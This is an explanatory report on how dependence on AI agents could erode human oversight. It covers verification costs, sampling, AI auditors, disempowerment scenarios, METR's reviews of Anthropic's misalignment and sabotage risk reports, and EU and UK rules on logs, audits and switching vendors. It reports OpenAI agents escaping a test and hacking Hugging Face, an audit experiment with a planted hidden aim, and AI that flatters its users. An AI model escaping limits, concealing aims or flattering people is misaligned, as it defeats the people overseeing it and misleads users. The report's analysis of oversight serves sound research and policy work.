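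*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how organisations could become unable to stop relying on AI. In its scenario, agents first handle e-mails and paperwork, and later run departments and supply chains. Business speeds up until people can't follow it, so organisations need more AI to keep pace with operations that AI already runs. Meanwhile, staff lose the skills they would need to take over again. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which a country could switch off only by doing itself enormous harm.

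Skills may start to disappear before AI can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have little reason to spend years learning work they expect AI to take over, and companies have little reason to train them.

Suppose a retailer's AI agents make 1,000 decisions a week about refunds, stock and prices, and one person can handle 250. Four people could replace the agents today. If the number of decisions doubles every year, replacing them after four years would take 64 people.

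Whether this traps the retailer depends on why the number grew. If it has sixteen times as many customers, it can probably afford 64 staff. If its agents have started changing prices every hour, it could go back to weekly changes, but it would lose sales to rivals that kept changing theirs hourly. So it may be much harder for one company to withdraw alone than for all of them to withdraw together. Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure any of these costs. Their argument is strongest where no authority can make competitors slow down at the same time, as between rival armies.

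### When checking becomes the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues model this problem using two costs. In simplified form, they are:

cost of automating a task = difficulty ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost of checking it = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating a task but leaves the cost of checking it unchanged. After four doublings, automating the task costs a sixteenth as much. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to hand to an agent but remain too expensive to check. The problem is worst where results take a long time to appear. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment can look fine for years. The problem hardly arises for work that is much easier to check than to do, such as a mathematical proof.

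The supply of people experienced enough to check agents' work could also shrink. Experts usually learn by doing junior work, which companies tend to automate early. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The remaining experts create training data whenever they correct an agent, which makes their own work easier to automate.

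Suppose the retailer's staff can review 1,000 decisions a week, that this never changes, and that 1% of the agents' decisions are wrong:

| Year | Decisions a week | Share reviewed | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 25% | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 12.5% | 80 | 70 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 6.25% | 160 | 150 |

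The reviewed share halves each year, falling to 1/2ᵗ after t years. More accurate agents would help, but errors will still increase unless the error rate falls as fast as output grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, and so approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### What sampling changes

Reviewing 6% of decisions can be enough to find out how often the agents are wrong. If staff review 1,000 of the 16,000 decisions at random, they can estimate the error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The precision depends almost entirely on how many decisions they review, so it would be about the same if the agents made 160,000 decisions and staff still reviewed 1,000.

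Sampling is much worse at correcting individual mistakes. In year four, staff would find about ten of the 160 wrong decisions, and the other 150 would be corrected only if the affected customers or suppliers complained. Rare disasters are even harder to catch this way. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, staff would take about ten weeks on average to find a case in their sample, and by then about 16 would have happened.

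The retailer can do better by sending the riskiest decisions to people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automatic handling for low-risk actions that are easy to undo, and human review for those that are irreversible or unusual. It also recommends planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and slowing the agents down when reviewers can't keep up. Slowing the agents would keep the share of decisions that people review from falling, but the retailer would lose some of the speed that made agents attractive.

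Reviewing a decision properly may also take longer than the example assumes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers can't reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone and need to supervise the work as it happens. Audit results also go out of date. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates how long an audit stays valid by dividing the error the auditor can tolerate by the rate at which the system drifts. The estimates range from months in medical AI to hours in financial trading.

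### What AI review changes

Suppose an AI auditor reads all 16,000 decisions, catches 90% of the wrong ones and falsely flags 5% of the rest. It raises 144 correct flags and 792 false ones, and the retailer's staff can just about check all 936. A year later, when output has doubled, they would face 1,872. Cutting the false flag rate to 1% would let staff keep up for less than two more years. AI review therefore delays the problem by several years, which is valuable, but the auditor has to keep improving if output keeps doubling.

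The retailer could avoid this limit by letting AI check the flags as well. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence if the agent and its auditor share blind spots. Staff could guard against this by regularly checking a random sample of the decisions the auditor did not flag, since a small amount of human review is much more useful when it is independent of the AI.

AI companies already review a far smaller share of their own agents' work than the retailer would in year four. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. That implies people see at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's reports imply that it escalates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' runs for review. These figures show that two of the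 companies that know most about AI already rely on it to choose which work people review. They don't show that the review is inadequate, since much of the work is presumably routine.

### Three different outcomes

An organisation can depend heavily on agents without having lost control for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them or change the institutions that use them. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way of restoring people's influence remains. This makes it possible to separate three outcomes that discussions of lock-in often run together:

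| Outcome | What it needs besides opaque systems | What could still reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Costly but reversible dependence | High switching costs, or staff who have lost their skills | Money, time and people who can relearn the work |
| Lasting power for a few firms or officials | Control of something with no good substitute, and enough influence to block new rules and new rivals | Elections, courts or competitors, if they still work |
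| Loss of influence by people in general | AI that replaces most work, including in government and the army, and competition so strong that owners and leaders lose control too | Possibly nothing |

The Post Office's dependence on Horizon has been costly but looks reversible, since it is now replacing the system.

Concentrated power becomes hard to reverse when a company or an official can also influence the bodies that might limit it, whether or not their activities are opaque. Concentration alone doesn't produce lasting power, let alone catastrophe. Microsoft has had a very strong position in office software for decades, and the UK's competition authority can still propose new rules for it.

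The general loss of influence could be mild or severe. In the mild form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even get richer, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the severe form, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The mild form could be hard to notice because the usual measures of prosperity would look good.

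### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the economic part of the argument leaves out ownership. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI and other capital. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems kept. The likely result is extreme concentration of wealth among people, which is the second outcome, not the third. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose companies that AI systems run but people own. They respond to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people could still vote and regulate AI.

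In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit wrote that someone can keep formal power but lose actual control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that people who hold power notice when they are losing it and fight back. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown.

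That history supports both of them. The kings fought and lost, and their successors peacefully gave up most of the power that remained. As Davidson says, it is hard to see why the few people in charge of the leading AI companies and governments would let the same thing happen to them, especially if they had honest AI advisers. But this is little comfort to anyone else, since most people own little capital, and votes matter less if officials can ignore the result without losing anything they need.

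### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat the public as passive and include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it. Workers have resisted new technology, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers struck over AI in 2023. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Jedlička doubts that all countries would follow the same path, because their laws and institutions differ.

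This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or happen everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect that people would stop it. The machine-breakers didn't keep machines out of the textile industry, and workers can't do much harm by striking against an employer that no longer needs them. Jedlička also expects workers and businesses whose income depends on AI to form a bloc that would defend it. Kulveit and colleagues add that countries that hold back may end up weaker than the others, so variety between countries helps only if the cautious ones can stay competitive or persuade others to join them.

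### What electricity and banks suggest

Societies have managed irreversible dependence before. Hardly anyone wants to switch off the power grid, but people want it to be safe, reliable and reasonably priced, and governments can require this even though they cannot do without electricity. Governments also regulate banks, insure deposits and step in when a bank fails. A society can therefore control a technology it is unable to give up, so the comparison with the power grid shows only that dependence on automated organisations could become irreversible, not that they would be beyond control.

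Unlike electricity, though, agents might do the work of the people who regulate them, by drafting the rules, inspecting the companies and advising the minister. Banking is a closer comparison, because it depends on judgement and can become too complicated to check. Catalini and colleagues mention the complex debt products that banks sold before the crash of 2008 as a case where innovation moved faster than checking. Governments tightened the rules afterwards, and still had officials who could examine a bank. If AI follows the same pattern, regulation will probably come after a serious failure. That would be good enough for most failures, but not for one that removed the ability to regulate.

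### Whether aligned AI would strengthen oversight

An AI system is aligned, in the usual sense, if it does what the people responsible for it want. Davidson argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's control over what happens to them, because people are often selfish or incompetent. Such systems could warn leaders about the likely results of competition and help rivals agree on limits. Because the handover is gradual, people would also have time to study it and respond, with far better tools than they have today.

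Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. Agents that faithfully serve a government department might put the department's interests above those of the minister or the public. Agents that serve a president personally would avoid that problem but would give the president powers that no president has had. Each agent could follow its instructions exactly while the institution as a whole served people less and less well.

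Davidson also tries to build the best case against his own view, a scenario in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies sell it, and few people hear or believe the warnings. He finds this coherent but unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other questions.

Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though researchers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that led to extinction, with most of the risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, decline to give a probability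 of extinction. Davidson's and Critch's numbers are personal judgements about different events, so they can't be compared directly. But much of the disagreement behind them is about the third step, particularly whether competition would still force leaders to give up control once they could see that they were losing it.

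## Which laws, contracts and technical measures reduce the risk

Most practical measures apply well before that point, while an organisation can still check its agents and leave its vendor. The European Union has passed the most relevant laws, but lawmakers wrote several before agents were common, and some don't cover the kitchen shop's refunds.

| Link in the chain | Measure | Who must act | Status in early December 2026 |
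|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | AI Act: logs and incident reports for high-risk systems | Vendors and deployers | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Evidence | AI Act: incident reports on the most capable models | Model developers | In force since August 2025 |
| Evidence | Product Liability Directive: disclosure in court | Makers of products, including software | Covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 |
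| Independent audit | Outside evaluation of AI developers | Model developers | Mostly voluntary |
| Exit | Data Act: switching between cloud services | Cloud providers | In force since September 2025 |
| Exit | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their technology suppliers | In force since January 2025 |
| Exit | UK regime for critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Rules in force since January 2025 |
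| Exit | Contract terms on export, notice and escrow | Deployers and vendors | Voluntary outside finance |
| Concentration | Competition law and public computing | Authorities and governments | Varies by country |

### Logs and incident reports

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The vendor and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years. These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments agreed that year moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A system put on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

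Refunds aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act doesn't require the kitchen shop to keep logs. If the shop used an agent to screen job applicants, it would have to keep them, but for most systems the Act doesn't specify which fields logs must contain. A log could therefore comply with the Act but lack a field an auditor needs. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, and Burnat and Davidson cite researchers who warn that vendors influence the bodies that write those standards.

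When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its vendor must tell the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. In practice, this duty will matter only once the other high-risk rules apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them if they don't. But "serious" means harm such as death, major damage or a breach of fundamental rights, so even a thousand wrongful refusals involving small purchases probably wouldn't count.

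The UK has no general AI law. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

Most of these duties are too new, or too far off, for anyone to have measured whether they reduce harm.

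### What an affected person can demand

The customer with the cracked kettle already has a right to see some of the record. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. The reply should include the complaint and the note on the account, if the shop still has them.

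Customers can sometimes get an explanation too. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles behind the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This is close to what a customer who is refused a refund needs, since neither the shop nor its vendor would make the final decision on what to disclose. But the right covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a refused refund on a kettle may not be significant enough.

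The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue over defective software, including AI. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply. In the Horizon cases, by contrast, missing evidence helped the Post Office. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. It would help someone whose faulty AI-controlled heater burned down their house, but not someone refused a refund.

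### How much an auditor needs to see

Outside auditors can have three kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and compare the outputs | Rare failures and their causes |
| Internal access | Examine the parameters and activations, or retrain a copy of the model | How the developer trained it, and what went wrong in earlier tests |
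| Documents and staff | Read training records, test results and incident files, and question the people involved | Anything the staff don't know or don't disclose |

Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. An auditor cannot try every possible input, so they can easily miss a failure that only unusual wording triggers. With access to the model's parameters, they can calculate which changes to an input make a failure more likely.

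Query results can also mislead. If a dangerous request is refused, the auditor may not know whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked the answer. Another product that uses the same model might not have that filter. An auditor with a copy of the model can test it without the filter, or retrain it briefly to see whether it can still answer the request. Documents help by showing where the developer has already found problems.

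The earlier experiment with a planted hidden aim supports this, since the only team that failed to find the aim was the one with an ordinary customer's access. But it involved only one model and four teams. Queries alone can answer many questions that matter to deployers, such as whether changing a customer's postcode changes a refund decision. Internal access matters most when an auditor has to show that something is absent, such as a concealed loyalty.

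Few auditors have a legal right of access to AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models, including their source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate them. Elsewhere, access depends mainly on the developer's consent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a pledge does not give auditors a legal right of access.

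### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented example of deep access is METR's work at Anthropic. It began on a small scale with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts and answered questions in writing and in conversation. In another review, published in May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, which suggests that a review can at least change what a vendor publishes.

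*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. The November reviews examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

| | October review | November reviews |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private report, plus data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, and about 15 interviews |
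| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | To redact the review or veto it | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They found the evidence about the models' behaviour much less convincing and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

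METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An index of test scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

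Access to Anthropic's private report gave a clearer picture of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but more reassuring than the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

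Anthropic also sets that threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. The update may be justified, but an audit is weaker when the audited company can revise the standard than when someone else sets it.

### Whether METR was independent

METR took no payment for the November work apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It had also negotiated the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether they affected its findings. But Anthropic could decline requests for information and decided what evidence outsiders saw. The work therefore wasn't an independent audit under the strict definition, which requires that access and publication don't depend on the vendor's goodwill.

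SE Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and personal ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. These are fair objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its reviews are worthless, since it published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic.

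The redactions are the bigger problem for anyone who has to rely on the results. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company because the missing material could help other developers go faster, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, asked again the same day, this time for a confidential copy by 11 December.

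Byrne's second request is hard to refuse on the grounds White gave, because a confidential copy would reach competitors only if it leaked. It also offers an alternative to publishing everything or trusting one evaluator, by letting a second body with different loyalties check the evidence in private. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

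METR read internal data and questioned staff, but according to Brinsa it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. On 15 October, while METR was still working on the November reviews, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff are working in Anthropic's offices, although the company can still require some redactions. The kitchen shop would still need someone to audit its agent to find out whether it refuses valid claims.

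### The right to switch cloud provider

The EU's Data Act limits how long cloud providers can delay customers who want to switch and how much they can charge them. A provider can't require more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to charge only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for it at all. They can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

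The Act applies to services that give customers on-demand remote access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. These services include much of the software that businesses rent online, so they probably include hosted models and agent platforms, although the definition doesn't mention AI. A platform built specially for one customer is exempt from many of the duties.

Customers can take the data they put in and the data their use generates, but not the provider's trade secrets. The shop should therefore get its complaints, decisions and logs, and probably the agent's stored memory. The vendor would probably refuse to hand over its instructions and the model's hidden reasoning. The two could argue at length over the parameters of a model fine-tuned on the shop's cases.

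Even a perfect export wouldn't make the next agent apply the 140 refund rules in the same way. If fees and data conversion account for a fifth of the large retailer's $0.5 million moving cost, abolishing them would lower the maximum its vendor could charge by only about $33,000 a year over three years. That reduction is worth having, but the retailer would still have to pay for testing and correcting the new agent.

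There is good evidence from the telephone market that portability can lower prices. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, Viard (2007) found that prices fell after US businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when changing phone company. The comparison with AI agents is limited, because an agent's memory, unlike a phone number, doesn't work identically after a change of provider.

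### Stricter rules for banks

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial firm that relies on a technology supplier for a critical or important function must document and test a plan for leaving that supplier. Before signing a contract, the firm must consider whether it is becoming too dependent on one supplier. The contract must let the firm and its regulators inspect the supplier, and must oblige the supplier to keep the service running while the firm moves away. These rules cover digital services in general, so they apply to a hosted AI agent that performs a critical or important function.

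EU supervisors also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so a bank using their models had to rely mainly on its contract unless it got the models through one of the listed cloud companies.

The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties. It applies only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, which must manage their risks, test how they would cope with severe disruption, and report major incidents to regulators and customers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not having designated any. The three providers that dominate cloud and computing for UK financial firms were obvious candidates.

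An exit plan that works for one bank may fail if forty banks switch suppliers in the same week. Their plans might all name the same alternative supplier, which wouldn't have enough chips for them all. Only a regulator that can see every plan is likely to notice this.

### What a contract can add

A deployer outside finance can write some of the same protections into its contract:

| Term | What to ask for | Where it falls short |
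|---|---|---|
| Export | Logs, memory and instructions in a documented format, at any time and for some months after the contract ends | The vendor's own instructions may stay behind |
| Notice of changes | Warning before the vendor changes the model, and a period when both versions are available | The vendor may not count a small update as a change |
| Escrow | A third party holds the platform's code and releases it if the vendor fails or withdraws the service | Code is of little use without the model, hardware and engineers |
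| Exit rehearsal | The vendor's cooperation with a yearly test | Staff have to spend time on it |

The notice period should be long enough for the deployer to run its test suite on the new version and fix what fails. The deployer can partly enforce this term with the outside tests that detect unannounced updates, but the contract needs to specify which changes require notice. Otherwise the deployer may prove that something changed and still get no remedy.

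In software escrow, a third party holds a copy of the source code so that the customer can hire programmers to maintain it if the supplier goes bankrupt. This works badly for AI models. Few developers would deposit the parameters of a leading model, since anyone who stole them from the escrow company would have the whole product, and the customer would need expensive hardware to run them. A more realistic arrangement is to put the platform's harness in escrow and check that it works with an open-weight model. Someone should install the deposited copy once a year, because missing files are much easier to get while the vendor is still in business.

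The shop could estimate what leaving would cost by rehearsing a switch. It could send a week's complaints to another vendor's agent, without letting it pay anyone, and count the decisions that differ and the hours staff spend resolving them. If yearly rehearsals cut the large retailer's moving cost from $0.5 million to $0.3 million, its vendor's price ceiling would fall by about $67,000 a year. Rehearsals that cost less than that each year would be worth running for their effect on price alone.

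A kitchen shop can't negotiate most of these terms, because large vendors sell to small customers on standard contracts. Laws that set minimum terms for everyone, such as the Data Act, help it more than a list of good clauses does. The shop doesn't need the vendor's agreement to save its own logs every week or to try a rival's agent on old complaints.

### People who can step in

No law mentioned here requires an organisation to prove that new staff could take over from an agent. The AI Act comes closest, because once its high-risk rules apply, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer could meet this duty with a trained supervisor who can stop the agent but couldn't do its work for a week, so rehearsing the takeover is a better safeguard.

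Lawmakers have done more to protect people who report wrongdoing. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. When an organisation replaces most of its staff with agents, these laws make each remaining employee more likely to speak up, but they can't fully make up for having three employees instead of forty.

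### More suppliers to choose from

Open-weight models are the most direct protection against a vendor that raises prices, changes its model or closes an account, and a deployer can use one without waiting for an authority to act. They are good enough to handle refunds, but the deployer then has to maintain the system, or pay a host to maintain it and check that the host serves the right model.

Governments can also pay for computing. The UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol gives researchers access to more than 5,000 advanced chips. The largest developers use far more, so this won't create a rival to them, but it could help auditors. Marciniak points out that universities without enough computing can't reproduce or challenge developers' claims, and that free credits from cloud companies may steer them towards research that suits those companies' platforms. Researchers who test a company's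 models on computers lent by that company also have a conflict of interest.

Competition authorities can block mergers, forbid a dominant company from favouring its own products, or require it to make its products work with rivals' products. The UK's proposed rules for Microsoft could be an early test of these powers in business AI. Marciniak considers such enforcement necessary but not sufficient, because people who depend on a dominant provider also need a way to contest its decisions while they are still its customers. For example, breaking up a company would not help a customer whose refund request its AI agent had already rejected.

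### What the remedies cost

Rules can strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. If audits and paperwork cost every vendor $2 million a year, they would take 10% of revenue at a company that earns $20 million and 0.02% at one that earns $10 billion. Something similar happened after the privacy law GDPR took effect in 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites initially cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17% on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and Google and Facebook gained share. Websites' use of suppliers had recovered by the end of 2018.

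To limit this effect, the AI Act provides simpler documents and lower maximum fines for small firms. Regulators could also tie the heaviest duties to a model's abilities or number of users. Exit rules help new vendors win customers, but they also make it cheaper for those customers to leave.

Wider access creates security risks. Anthropic argues that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors, and giving auditors copies of the parameters creates more places to steal them from. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run internal tests through a controlled interface or in a secure facility, so that the parameters never leave the developer. This solves much of the problem for audits, but not for open-weight models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that people can remove those models' safeguards fairly easily and that a release can't be undone. An open-weight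 model can protect the shop from its vendor, but fraudsters can use it too, and no vendor can cut off their access.

Remedies can also work against one another. If fines depend on evidence, a vendor gains by keeping less of it, so fines work better when the law also requires vendors to keep logs or lets courts presume that missing logs would have counted against them.

An audit can also reassure people without testing anything. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law. But job applicants can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the rules.

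Even a published audit may cover only paperwork. Burnat and Davidson note that auditors and vendors sometimes negotiate which data and measures an audit will use. A deployer can ask whether the auditor chose the cases, whether it ran the system or only read about it, and whether it was free to publish a bad result.
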